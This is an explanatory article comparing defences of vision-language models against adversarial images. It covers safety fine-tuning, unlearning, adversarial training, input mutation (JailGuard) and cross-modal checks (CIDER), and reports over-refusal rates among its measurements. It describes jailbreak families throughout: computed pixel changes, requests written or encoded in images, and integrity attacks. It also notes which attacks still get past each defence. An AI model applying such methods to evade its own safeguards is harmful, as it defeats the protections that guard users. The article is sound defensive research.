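# Reactive and proactive defences against adversarial images: input mutation, cross-modal consistency checks and safety fine-tuning compared

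## Adversarial images and the two kinds of defence

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has made or altered to make an AI model misbehave. The targets are vision-language models (VLMs), language models that accept images as well as text, such as chatbots that can answer questions about a photograph. Some attackers want a VLM to produce material it would ordinarily refuse to, such as instructions for a crime. Others want it to report something that is not in the picture. Researchers divide defences into two broad kinds. Proactive defences change the model before anyone attacks it, usually by training it further on examples of requests it should refuse. Reactive defences leave the model as it is and act on each input as it arrives, by altering it, cleaning it or checking it for signs of manipulation.

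### How an image reaches the language model

A typical VLM has three parts. An image encoder converts the picture into features, lists of numbers that represent what the picture contains. Many developers use CLIP, an encoder trained on pairs of images and captions so that a picture and a fitting caption receive similar numbers. A connector, sometimes called a projector, then translates the features into the kind of input the language model normally receives for words. The language model writes an answer based on the translated features and the user's text.

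*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes how a multimodal model processes its inputs in three steps. Each input Xᵢ passes through its own encoder, Zᵢ = Eᵢ(Xᵢ). A fusion step combines the results, Z = f(Z₁, …, Zₙ). The last step produces the output, Y = g(Z). The image therefore affects the answer through the same Z as the typed request, but it is never a string of words that a text filter could read.

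Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, mostly on text. In *MMJ-Bench*, a benchmark that runs many attacks and defences on the same set of models, Weng, Xu and colleagues (2025) give two reasons why these refusals may not extend to images. First, text is made of discrete units, so an attacker can replace a word but not alter it slightly, whereas pixel values can change in very small steps. Even a 224 by 224 pixel image has about 150,000 of these values, so an attacker can search an enormous number of near-identical images for one that misleads the model. Second, the language model learned its refusals without images and generalises them poorly to this new kind of input.

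Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, add a less obvious cause, the further training that teaches a language model to use images. This training commonly updates the connector and the language model but leaves the encoder unchanged. If it contains no safety examples, the model loses some of its refusals, and it loses more when the training changes more of its parameters. On this account, the model is already less safe before anyone attacks it. They also report a result that is in some tension with this explanation. VLMs that give unsafe answers to a request with an image tend to become safe again when the image is removed, which suggests that the refusals are often still there and that the image keeps the model from using them. A well-placed reminder might then bring them back, whereas only more training would restore refusals that were truly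 lost.

Adding an image can sometimes make an attack less successful. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) tested five frontier VLMs on harmful requests that the models had to decode first. Each encoded request was presented as text alone, as a picture of that text, or as text beside a fixed, unrelated picture. Both versions with a picture succeeded less often than text alone on every model. The largest drop, 73 percentage points on gemini-2.5-flash-lite, occurred with ECSO, a defence in which the model checks its own answer and, if the answer looks harmful, replaces the picture with a caption and tries again from text. ECSO runs this check only when the input contains an image, so even an unrelated picture triggers it. Success also fell in some cases with no added defence, when the picture itself contained the encoded request. The paper attributes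 this to caution that the models apply to images, but this could not be confirmed without access to the internals of the commercial systems. These results concern encoded requests and do not contradict the more common finding that moving a plainly worded harmful request into a picture makes a VLM less safe.

### What the attacks exploit

Optimisation-based attacks exploit the encoder's sensitivity to small changes in an image. Attackers compute changes to the pixel values that make the answer they want more likely, often keeping the changes too small to notice. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports that CLIP, used on its own, correctly classified 87.4% of the images in a pet data set, but only 1.0% after an attack that changed no pixel value by more than 1/255. A VLM built on such an encoder has the same weakness, and changes computed on one model often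 work on another.

Generation-based attacks put the harmful request in plain view in the image, as written words or a depicted scene, and pair it with innocent-looking text. They exploit the gap between what a model can read in an image and what its refusals cover. Weng and colleagues suggest that better visual understanding makes VLMs more exposed, which would mean that the problem does not go away as models improve. The request is legible, however, and Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), who introduced the CIDER detector in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*, note that ordinary text-recognition software can be an effective check on such images, though it fails against computed pixel changes.

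In an encoded-image attack, the picture shows the request only in disguised form, and the model has to work it out. The attack exploits the model's reasoning ability and the practice of checking image and text separately, since neither has to look harmful on its own. Weng and colleagues divide attacks only into generation and optimisation, but encoded-image attacks deserve a separate category because software that would catch a written request may miss a disguised one.

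Attackers can use all three families for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce content its safety training should make it refuse. They can also use computed pixel changes for what Jain and colleagues call an integrity attack, in which the user asks an ordinary question and receives a false description of the picture. Ye and colleagues cite a case in which Google's Bard chatbot misdescribed adversarial images prepared on other models 22% of the time. Because the user's request in an integrity attack is legitimate, training a model to refuse improper requests offers no obvious help. A method that removes pixel noise might help against both kinds of attack. Of 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 20 concern integrity and 21 concern safety and jailbreaks. Most of the others deal with hijacking a model's instructions or tools, or with corrupting its training data.

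### Where each defence belongs

Weng and colleagues distinguish proactive from reactive defences by timing. Proactive defences aim to prevent attacks, while reactive defences respond to an attack that is under way or that someone has detected, and aim to limit its effect. Xu and colleagues make nearly the same distinction but define each kind more narrowly, with proactive defences working during training and reactive ones detecting attacks while the model is in use. The main measures are classified below, where "weights" means the numbers that a model acquires in training.

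| Measure | What it does | Kind | Changes the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning | Trains the model further on harmful and harmless image-text requests with the desired answers | Proactive | Yes |
| Unlearning | Trains the model to forget harmful content | Proactive | Yes |
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on attacked inputs | Proactive | Yes |
| Protective prompt | Puts a safety instruction in front of the input | Reactive | No |
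| Input mutation | Makes altered copies of the input and compares the model's answers to them | Reactive | No |
| Cross-modal consistency check | Tests whether image and text relate as they would in an ordinary input | Reactive | No |

Protective prompts are somewhat hard to classify. A developer writes a fixed safety instruction in advance and attaches it to every input, hostile or harmless, which sounds like prevention. Weng and colleagues still count this as reactive. Preparing a defence in advance doesn't make it proactive, because any reactive defence has to be in place before the attack arrives. The table instead divides defences by where they intervene. Proactive measures alter the model, while reactive ones alter or inspect what passes through it.

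In older work on machine-learning security, "reactive" and "proactive" have a different meaning. In *Wild Patterns* (2017), reactive defences, which include frequent retraining, counter past attacks, and proactive ones prevent future attacks. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) likewise calls defenders reactive if they improve a system as new attacks are discovered, and proactive if they anticipate those attacks. It adds that most of the defence literature could be called reactive, since small pixel changes are already a known threat. By these older definitions, fine-tuning a VLM on a collection of known jailbreaks is also reactive. The difference matters because "proactive" can suggest that a fine-tuned model is ready for attacks nobody has seen, which the definition used for VLMs does not guarantee.

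### Two other ways to divide the field

Fu and Zhang sort defences by whether and when they change the model's parameters. Training-time defences change them before deployment, typically by training on attacked images. Test-time adaptation changes a small set of them while the model is in use, for example by adjusting a learned prompt for each incoming image. Training-free defences leave the parameters alone and alter the image or its features. Changing the model does not by itself make a defence proactive, since a defence that adjusts parameters in response to the image it receives is reactive on any reasonable reading of Weng and colleagues.

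Their survey covers misclassification by CLIP-type models, not jailbreaks. On the pet images, the best of the training-time methods they compare kept 41.2% accuracy under attack, while a training-free method named COLA kept 77.2%. This large gap favours acting on the input, but the ranking may not carry over to jailbreaks, because restoring an image's correct label is a different task from getting a chatbot to refuse.

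A third scheme, from *JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), divides detectors into those that act before the system queries the model and those that act afterwards. For example, a filter can measure how improbable a prompt's wording is before the query, or scan the finished answer for harmful content afterwards. Zhang and colleagues place JailGuard, their input-mutation detector, before the query. This is correct for the original input, which the system withholds from the model until the detector reaches a verdict. But JailGuard reaches that verdict by sending altered copies of the input to the same model and comparing the answers, so Ye and colleagues classify it as output validation.

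The same detector is therefore in opposite categories in two papers, and it seems more useful to classify detectors by whether they need answers from the model they protect. If a detector needs them, its results depend on how that model behaves, including how readily it refuses. CIDER compares image and text using its own encoders, so it flags the same inputs whichever model it protects.

### Cleaning an image without judging it

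A service could remove noise from every incoming image before passing it to the VLM. It would treat ordinary photographs and attacks alike, without trying to detect attacks or block anyone. Ye and colleagues describe two real defences of roughly this kind. BlueSuffix purifies images and rewrites the accompanying text. SmoothVLM adds random noise to blunt small adversarial patches, and Ye and colleagues report that it reduced the success rate of such attacks to below 5% on two leading VLMs.

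Cleaning is reactive under the definition that Weng and colleagues use, because it limits the effect of an attack in progress. It fits neither category as Xu and colleagues word them, since it is neither training nor detection. Their wording is probably too narrow, because their own examples of reactive defence include AdaShield, which steers the model with a protective prompt and flags nothing. Earlier work on image classifiers had already combined cleaning with detection. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes MagNet, in which detectors look for images far from ordinary ones and a second component cleans whatever the detectors let through.

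A defence that only cleans images never refuses a harmless request, but its failures go unnoticed. Xu and colleagues ran adversarial images through a denoiser and found that a significant number still jailbroke the model. The same denoiser was more useful for detection. Their method, CIDER, measures how far the image's similarity to the text falls after denoising and refuses the request if the fall is large. When they passed the denoised image to the model instead of refusing, ordinary performance hardly suffered, but much of the protection disappeared.

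### How researchers count success

Papers on these defences often report three rates. The attack success rate is the share of attack inputs that draw a harmful answer. The detection rate is the share of attack inputs that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags.

In an invented test with 100 attacks and 100 harmless inputs, a model with no defence gives a harmful answer to 60 of the attacks, so the attack success rate is 60%. A second run adds a detector that refuses every input it flags. It flags 80 of the attacks and 5 of the harmless inputs, so its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 5%. If the model refuses 8 of the 20 attacks that get past the detector and answers the other 12, the attack success rate with the defence is 12%.

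The 12% success rate cannot be calculated from the 80% detection rate. The detector might have caught all 60 of the attacks that worked, which would leave a success rate of zero, or 40 of the attacks it flagged might have been ones the model would have refused anyway, which would leave 20%. Papers also differ in what they count as an attack. Zhang and colleagues keep only inputs that had already succeeded against the undefended model, while Xu and colleagues count every adversarial pair they generated, including those the model resists, so the two papers' detection rates have different denominators. Some papers also report accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector labels correctly, which in the invented test is 175 out of 200, or 87.5%. Accuracy is a poor guide to daily use, where attacks are rare. If one input in a thousand were an attack, the same detector would flag about 62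 harmless inputs for every attack it caught.

The meaning of "harmless" also varies. Xu and colleagues set CIDER's threshold so that 95% of clean images pass, but they paired those images with harmful text. The remaining 5% is therefore a false-alarm rate for unaltered images, and it is weak evidence of how often CIDER would flag innocent questions. A defence without a detector has no false-alarm rate, but it can do equivalent damage through over-refusal, where the model itself refuses harmless requests.

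The attack success rate also depends on the judge, normally another AI model that decides whether an answer is harmful. In MMJ-Bench, an attack that shows the request as written words in an image averaged 52% when GPT-4 judged and 25% when a specialised classifier did. Weng and colleagues think GPT-4 counts any harmful description as a success, while the classifier counts only a direct answer to the request. They also warn that a low rate can reflect incompetence. One model in their test had a low rate on written requests because it merely repeated the words in the picture.

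### What each side can get at

Access to the model limits what both attackers and defenders can do. Pauling, Gimson and colleagues (2022), in *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures*, define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture, parameters and gradients. Gradients show how the output responds to each small change in the input. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the results. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, and might know, for example, which public encoder a commercial VLM uses.

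Computing pixel changes directly requires white-box access. Attackers without it can prepare the image on a substitute model and hope that it transfers, or estimate the gradients from many queries. Generation-based and encoded-image attacks require only the ability to submit a picture. Of the 65 studies that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box, 4 grey-box and 9 mixed. An adaptive attack exploits knowledge of the defence, which is separate from knowledge of the model.

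Defenders' access to the model also limits which defences they can use. Safety fine-tuning, unlearning and adversarial training require access to the weights, so a company that only queries someone else's VLM has to rely on protective prompts, input mutation or a consistency check. Ye and colleagues list AdaShield, JailGuard and CIDER as workable with black-box access. Some reactive methods, such as those that correct the model's activations as it answers, also require access to its internals.

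Publishing a model's weights makes reactive defences less useful relative to safety fine-tuning. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the developer's detector, so a reactive defence protects only the services that keep it. Safety fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, so downloaded copies retain it, although further training can deliberately or accidentally erode the model's refusals.

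## The case for safety fine-tuning before deployment

Supporters of proactive defence argue that a VLM answers harmful requests because of its weights, so the developer should correct the weights. A corrected model refuses on its own, without a detector or extra queries. Supporters also distrust the alternatives. Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, point out that output filters often rely on a general-purpose model not designed to judge harmfulness. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, object that hand-written protective prompts often block harmless inputs.

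In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) apply this idea using VLGuard, the first public safety training dataset for VLMs. They begin by explaining how these models became unsafe.

### How training on images weakened earlier safety training

Zong and colleagues measured how much safety a language model loses when developers train it to use images. They gave several language models, and the VLMs built from them, the same harmful text-only requests and counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused all of about 500 plainly worded requests, but MiniGPT-v2, a VLM built from it, answered 19% of them. The change was smaller for LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answered 6.5%, compared with 3.3% for its parent model, Vicuna-7B.

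The training data explain part of this. Language models wrote much of LLaVA's training set, and when Zong and colleagues ran a harmful-content classifier over it, they found 247 flagged examples, including explicit sexual material, insults aimed at religions and ready-made jailbreaks. Retraining without these examples helped only a little and was not enough to restore the refusals, as LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered 5.8% of the plain requests. The classifier probably missed some harmful examples, so the experiment does not measure how much safety a model loses when its image training data are entirely harmless.

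Zong and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B was less safe after training with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones, than after full training. The LoRA version answered 10.6% of the plain requests, against 6.5% for the fully trained version. This fits poorly with the survey by Ye and colleagues, which links greater loss of safety to training that changes more parameters. Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA absorbs a handful of harmful examples more readily. After they removed the flagged examples, the two versions were almost equal, at 6.0% and 5.8%, which suggests that the content of the data mattered more here than the number of parameters trained.

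If further training caused the damage, further training might also repair it, provided that the new data show the model what to refuse.

### What the VLGuard data contain

VLGuard has 2,000 training images and 1,000 test images, all from five existing collections. The training images include 900 Flickr photographs that people had labelled as private or public and 500 hateful memes. The rest are deceptive advertisements, political memes and pictures of harmful objects. The harmful content falls into four categories: privacy, risky behaviour, deception and hateful speech. Risky behaviour covers violence, sexual material, political content and requests for medical or legal advice.

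GPT-4V, a commercial VLM, wrote the instructions and answers. It first classified each image as harmful or harmless. For a harmful image, it wrote one instruction about the picture and a refusal that explained the harm. For a harmless image, it wrote two instructions, one that should be answered and one that should be refused. For example, a photograph of a woman watching a musician comes with a question about her expression and a request for personal details about the people shown.

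| Image | Instruction | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | An ordinary, helpful answer |
| Safe | Unsafe | A refusal with reasons |
| Unsafe | One instruction about the image | A refusal with reasons |

Each safe image appears with both a safe and an unsafe instruction, so the model has to use the text to decide whether to refuse. But every unsafe image leads to a refusal, so a model could learn to refuse whenever it sees certain things, regardless of the instruction.

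The training set has about 3,000 instruction-answer pairs. The paper's main text lists 977 harmful and 1,023 safe images, while an appendix reverses these numbers, and its subcategories do add up to 1,023 harmful images. The reliability of the labels matters more. One of the researchers judged 100 images without seeing GPT-4V's verdicts and agreed with it on 81. In 11 of the disagreements, GPT-4V had accepted the image as safe and the researcher considered it unsafe. Some of the training examples therefore probably train the model to give the wrong response.

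### The training objective and the role of harmless examples

Safety fine-tuning uses the ordinary method for training a model to imitate answers. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, write out the objective. Let T be the text of a request, I the image and y the desired answer, made up of the tokens (words or parts of words) y₁ to yₙ. The loss for one example is

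ℓ(T, I, y) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, T, I)

This number is small when the model assigns a high probability to each token of the desired answer, given the request and the tokens before it. Training changes the weights θ to reduce the total over two groups of examples:

L(θ) = Σ ℓ(T, I, refusal) over harmful requests + Σ ℓ(T, I, ordinary answer) over harmless requests

Without the second sum, a model could reach a very low loss by refusing everything. VLGuard includes roughly 1,000 harmless instructions, but these were too few. Zong and colleagues tested the tuned models on XSTest, which includes 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). LLaVA-1.5-7B originally answered 91% of these, but only 42% after training on VLGuard alone. When the researchers added 5,000 examples from LLaVA's original training data, it answered 81%.

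The source of the extra examples hardly mattered, since 5,000 text-only examples from another data set gave the same 81%. Ordinary tests of image understanding would not have revealed the problem, because their questions rarely sound dangerous. The original model averaged 61.4 on two such tests, and the model that refused most of the odd-sounding questions averaged 61.6.

A developer can use the data in two ways. In post-hoc fine-tuning, the developer briefly trains a finished VLM on VLGuard and the 5,000 helpful examples. Fine-tuning all the parameters of LLaVA-1.5-7B this way took less than an hour on two A100 GPUs. In mixed fine-tuning, the developer adds VLGuard to the full data set that teaches the VLM to use images, so the model never goes through a stage without safety examples. VLGuard then makes up only 0.3% of LLaVA's training data for that stage and 0.1% of MiniGPT-v2's. Mixing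 suits a developer who is about to train a new model anyway.

### What VLGuard achieved in 2024

The table below shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with full fine-tuning. Lower is better in the first four rows. FigStep is a generation-based attack that writes the harmful request into the image.

| Test | Original | Post-hoc | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep attacks that succeed | 90.4% | 0% | 0% |
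| Unsafe instructions answered, safe image | 87.5% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Unsafe images answered | 72.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Simple text jailbreaks that succeed | 78.3% | 13.1% | 10.6% |
| Harmless but dangerous-sounding questions answered | 91.2% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Ordinary answers judged better than GPT-4V's | 18.8% | 19.0% | 20.8% |

The FigStep result is the most impressive, since VLGuard was not built from FigStep images. The text jailbreak row shows that safety fine-tuning did more than restore the safety LLaVA had lost in image training, because 69% of these jailbreaks already worked on its language model, Vicuna-7B, before that training. Results were less complete for MiniGPT-v2, which still answered 12% of unsafe images after post-hoc training and 10% after mixed training.

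The title's claim of "almost no cost" holds for the quality of ordinary answers. Three people who compared answers without knowing which model had written them preferred the tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B in 50% to 55% of harmless cases. The drawback, shown in the fifth row, is that the tuned model refuses about one harmless question in five. It still answers more of them than Vicuna-7B, which answered 74%.

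Zong and colleagues also tested whether safety fine-tuning works on kinds of harm missing from the training data. They trained a model on 500 VLGuard images with everything related to privacy removed, and it still refused all the unsafe privacy images in the test set. This supports the claim that the model learns something more general than a list of forbidden topics. The test is fairly easy, though, because the training and test images come from the same collections and GPT-4V wrote the instructions for both.

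Stronger attacks had more success. An automated black-box attack, in which another language model keeps revising the request, succeeded 62% of the time on the original LLaVA, 34% after post-hoc tuning and 20% after mixed tuning. The researchers also tried a white-box attack that computes pixel changes using the tuned model itself. Post-hoc tuning had reduced the share of toxic outputs from 39% to 15% with an ordinary image, but the attack raised it to 38%, nearly the original level. The tuned model was still safer than the original, which reached 49% under the same attack. Zong and colleagues present VLGuard as a defence against black-box attackers and leave white-box attacks to later work.

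### Unlearning on text alone

Collecting harmful images with suitable refusals takes a lot of work, and a developer would have to do it again for audio or video. Text is much easier to obtain. Zong and colleagues tested whether text alone would be enough by fine-tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on an existing text-only safety set, plus the same 5,000 helpful examples. The model then refused every plain harmful request in text, but FigStep still succeeded 87% of the time and the model answered 85% of unsafe instructions about safe images. They concluded that VLMs need safety data that includes images.

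Chakraborty and colleagues came to almost the opposite conclusion using a different kind of training. They argue that images and text both pass through the language model, which alone writes the answer. If training stops the language model from writing harmful text, it should not matter whether the request arrived as words or as a picture.

The loss they used for unlearning has three parts:

L = −0.5 · ℓ(harmful request, harmful answer) + ℓ(harmful request, refusal) + KL(original model ‖ updated model) on harmless requests

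The minus sign reverses the first part, so training lowers the probability of the harmful answer. The second part is the same as in safety fine-tuning. The third uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, to keep the updated model's answers to harmless requests close to the original ones. Training changes only the language model, not the encoder or connector.

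Chakraborty and colleagues suspect that safety fine-tuning makes a model memorise a refusal for each kind of prompt it has seen. If an unfamiliar attack gets such a model to begin a harmful answer, the model tends to carry on, because language models continue text plausibly. A model that has also learned to avoid harmful continuations may change course partway through. They show an example of this, but their explanation remains a hypothesis.

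Text-only unlearning reduced the success rate of an attack that pairs perturbed images with harmless text from 76% to 8% on LLaVA-1.5 and from 55% to 2% on LLaVA-1.6. On a mixed collection of image-text jailbreaks, the success rate fell from about 40% to below 2% on both models. Training took a little over two hours on one GPU, compared with about 14 hours for training with images. Accuracy on questions about images stayed the same. However, unlearning may have made LLaVA-1.5's answers to text questions worse, since a model trained to predict human preferences scored them 0.31 on one set of questions, down from 0.49.

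Chakraborty and colleagues also conclude that unlearning with images brings no added benefit, but their evidence for this is weaker. The text version learned from a broad collection of harmful requests, while the image version learned only from the small FigStep set. They attribute the difference in results to how much harm each data set covers. The experiment shows that broad text data can be better than narrow image data, but it did not test broad image data. It also does not fully explain the disagreement with Zong and colleagues, who used different text data and a different training method. The unlearning term may be what makes text training carry over to images, but neither group trained on the same text with and without it.

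Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, repeated the experiment on three VLMs that connect images and language in different ways, and the main result held up. After text unlearning, FigStep succeeded less than 5% of the time on all three. The researchers then made 90 new images that also contained written requests, but in 11 different styles, and these recovered 58% to 69% of the behaviour that unlearning had suppressed. The language models evidently still had the harmful knowledge and had mostly learned to refuse when a request looked familiar. This is a serious problem for the argument from architecture, which implies that the style of the writing should make no difference because each VLM passes all images through the same language model.

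Their remedy, CrossInf, keeps the training data in one modality. It uses a small set of examples from the other modality to estimate which parts of the model carry the effect of training between text and images, then applies unlearning only to those parts. In their summary of results, this reduced the success rate of the varied written images from 19.2% to 0%. The starting figure is much lower than 58% to 69%, probably because the paper uses two measures. One counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, including gibberish, and the other relies on a safety classifier.

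Unlearning on images protected less well against text attacks. On LLaVA-1.5, 13.9% of text requests still succeeded, as measured by the classifier, and CrossInf lowered this to 1.4%. A developer with only one kind of data would therefore do better with text.

### Adversarial training

Safety fine-tuning and unlearning both teach a model which requests to refuse. Adversarial training has a different purpose, which is to keep the model's behaviour stable when someone makes small changes to the input. Lu and colleagues give the standard formula:

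min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is an image, y the correct output, f the model with weights θ, and L the loss. S is the set of permitted pixel changes δ, usually those too small to notice, and E is the average over the training examples. The formula describes two alternating steps. The inner step, max, holds the model fixed and searches for the change that causes the largest error. The outer step, min, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. After many rounds, changes within S should have little effect.

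The formula contains no term for harm. If a model answers a harmful request written in an image, making the model stable means it will still answer after small pixel changes. Stability could nevertheless help against integrity attacks. Safety fine-tuning, by contrast, can teach a model which requests to refuse, but computed pixel changes can produce features unlike any in its training, for which it has learned no response.

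Making CLIP-type encoders more stable lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. In Fu and Zhang's pet-image comparison, an adversarially trained version of CLIP called TeCoA correctly classified 62.1% of unaltered images, about 25 percentage points below ordinary CLIP, and 38.4% under attack. FARE, which trains the encoder to give an attacked image nearly the same features as the clean one, correctly classified 79.4% of unaltered images but only 31.1% under attack.

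Lu and colleagues adapted adversarial training to jailbreaks in ProEAT, since renamed E²AT. They first trained the connector so that clean and attacked images gave similar features, which takes much less computation than training the whole model. They then trained the connector and language model together to refuse harmful requests with attacked images and attacked text, while continuing to answer ordinary ones. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average success rate over five types of attack fell from 45.2% to 5.4%, compared with 11.2% for VLGuard. One family of text jailbreaks succeeded 8% of the time against ProEAT and 50% against VLGuard, but VLGuard did better on FigStep images, stopping all of them while 18% succeeded against ProEAT.

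Accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 54.5% to 57.7% on LLaVA but fell from 65.0% to 61.5% on mPLUG-Owl2, another VLM. A larger problem is that the main comparison includes no attacks that depend on small computed pixel changes, the one threat that the formula directly addresses. Three of its five attack types are text jailbreaks, and the other two put harmful content visibly in the picture.

Yin and colleagues did test that threat. To save computation, the attack step of their method, SafeMLLM, replaces the image's features with adjustable embeddings placed before the written request, and searches for values that make the model comply. SafeMLLM then trains the model to refuse despite those embeddings. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA. In the two pixel attacks, the attacker had full access to the model after its safety training.

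| Attack | No defence | VLGuard | SafeMLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes computed to make the model agree (ImgJP) | 67% | 62% | 3% |
| Pixel changes computed to produce toxic text (VAA) | 49% | 9% | 0% |
| Request written in the image (FigStep) | 43% | 1% | 0% |

VLGuard stopped nearly all the written requests and most of the VAA attacks, but did little against ImgJP. On the 7B model, ImgJP succeeded 88% of the time after VLGuard training, up from 75% before. SafeMLLM did well in all three rows, including FigStep, although it never trained on images with writing in them. Its training examples are harmful requests with a perturbation added, and the desired answer is always a refusal. It probably did well because this trains the model to refuse harmful requests and resist perturbations at the same time.

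SafeMLLM needs harmless examples for the same reason as VLGuard. When Yin and colleagues left out the ordinary image-question pairs, the quality of InstructBLIP-13B's answers to everyday questions fell from 7.3 to 2.0 on a ten-point scale, because the model refused so many of the questions. LLaVA-13B's score hardly changed, so the amount of harmless data a developer needs seems to depend on the model.

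### What followed the 2024 results

The VLGuard and text-unlearning results are now mainly of historical interest as measures of safety. They come from open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, mostly released in 2023, and a low attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 is weak evidence about the safety of a current commercial VLM. The diagnosis and the practice of mixing refusals with ordinary answers have held up better.

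Adversarial training extended the approach in 2025 to attacks that VLGuard had not covered, and CrossInf revised text-only unlearning in 2026. Other work has changed the safety data. *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, reports that earlier fine-tuning methods either fail on difficult cases or upset the balance between helpfulness and safety. It attributes both problems to a lack of visual reasoning about safety: the models do not work out what the pictures imply about a request. Its data set uses several images per example and adds labels that spell out the reasoning step by step. VLGuard's refusals also came with explanations, but each concerned a single picture. With several pictures, a model can practise on requests whose danger becomes clear only when it considers the pictures together.

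## The case for altering the input and comparing the answers

Safety fine-tuning trains a model on examples of what it should refuse, so it is least reliable against attacks that differ from those examples. Input mutation relies on the assumption that small changes affect attacks and ordinary inputs differently, so it doesn't require a description of what harm looks like. JailGuard, which Zhang and colleagues first posted in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, applies this idea to both text and images. It treats an input as an attack if the model's answers to altered copies of it differ too much.

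### Why attacks might be fragile

Zhang and colleagues found that existing attacks mainly depend on a specific template or on small but intricate changes to the input. The attacker has searched for a template or changes that get past the model's refusals, and altering the input further, even at random, can stop the attack from working. The model then gives a very different answer, often a refusal. An ordinary question about an ordinary photograph has no such template or changes to disrupt, so blurring the photograph slightly should not change the answer much.

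This reasoning fits optimisation-based attacks best. It applies less clearly to generation-based attacks, because blurred words that remain legible still contain the same request. To change the answer, an alteration has to interfere with how the model reads the words, for example by turning them upside down or covering some of them.

*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (2024), which introduced the SmoothVLM defence, assumes that adversarial patches are q-unstable with error ε, meaning that altering q% of a patch's pixels defeats the attack with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The defender usually doesn't know where the patch is, so must mask q% of the pixels across the whole image. If masking the rest of the image lowers the chance of a successful defence by at most μ, that chance is still at least 1 − ε − μ. The bound is useful only if ε and μ are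 small, which has to be tested by experiment.

Experiments suggest that the effectiveness of input mutation depends heavily on the type of alteration. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports that blurring or compressing the images cut the success rate of a pixel attack on the vision-language model Qwen-VL from 92% to below 10%, whereas slight random noise left it at 91%.

Answers to ordinary images can be unstable too. *SHAPE* (2025), which introduces a method for training VLMs on preferences between answers, notes that even flipping an image at random can substantially change a VLM's answer. Input mutation can therefore detect attacks only if it changes the answers to adversarial inputs more than the answers to harmless ones, by enough for a threshold to separate the two.

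### From eight answers to one verdict

JailGuard makes N = 8 altered copies by default and queries the protected model with each. It converts every answer i into an embedding Vᵢ by averaging the vectors that a standard language-processing library assigns to its words. It then computes the cosine similarity of each pair of answers:

Sᵢⱼ = (Vᵢ · Vⱼ) / (‖Vᵢ‖ ‖Vⱼ‖)

The result is a table with eight rows and eight columns. Row i shows how similar answer i is to all eight answers, including itself. JailGuard divides each entry by the total of its row, so that the row adds up to 1 and has the form of a probability distribution:

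Qᵢ(k) = Sᵢₖ / (Sᵢ₁ + … + Sᵢ₈)

It compares every two rows using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

Dᵢⱼ = Σₖ Qᵢ(k) log [Qᵢ(k) / Qⱼ(k)]

Two very similar answers resemble the remaining answers to about the same degree, so their rows are alike and the divergence between them is near zero. An answer that differs from the others has a different row, which makes the divergence larger. JailGuard flags an image input if any value of Dᵢⱼ reaches 0.025.

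This rule alone would miss attacks that fail in every altered copy, because the model's eight refusals would resemble one another and the divergence would be low. JailGuard therefore also flags any input for which every answer contains a stock refusal phrase.

Suppose someone submits an adversarial image with a harmful request, and the model responds to three altered copies. It complies with the first two and refuses the third. The two harmful answers have a similarity of 0.95, and each has a similarity of 0.5 to the refusal.

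| | Similarities to answers 1, 2, 3 | Row total | Row as a distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 (harmful) | 1, 0.95, 0.5 | 2.45 | 0.408, 0.388, 0.204 |
| Answer 2 (harmful) | 0.95, 1, 0.5 | 2.45 | 0.388, 0.408, 0.204 |
| Answer 3 (refusal) | 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 2.00 | 0.250, 0.250, 0.500 |

The divergence between the first and third rows is

D₁₃ = 0.408 log(0.408/0.250) + 0.388 log(0.388/0.250) + 0.204 log(0.204/0.500) ≈ 0.187

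This is more than seven times the threshold, so JailGuard flags the input. The first and second rows have a divergence of only about 0.001. Suppose instead that a user asks for a description of a holiday photograph and the three answers have similarities of 0.97 (first and second), 0.96 (first and third) and 0.98 (second and third). The largest divergence, between the first and third rows, is then about 0.0006, so the input passes.

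JailGuard flags an input if any two answers differ enough, so it can detect an attack that survives almost every alteration. If seven of eight answers are identical, the eighth triggers a flag once its similarity to the others falls to about 0.72.

The exact formula seems to matter little. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the divergence with the mean squared difference between rows, average accuracy on 1,000 text inputs fell only from 80.4% to 78.2%. Embeddings from BERT, a language model that takes context into account, gave no better results than averaged word vectors, even though averaging ignores word order and can make two answers with opposite meanings look alike.

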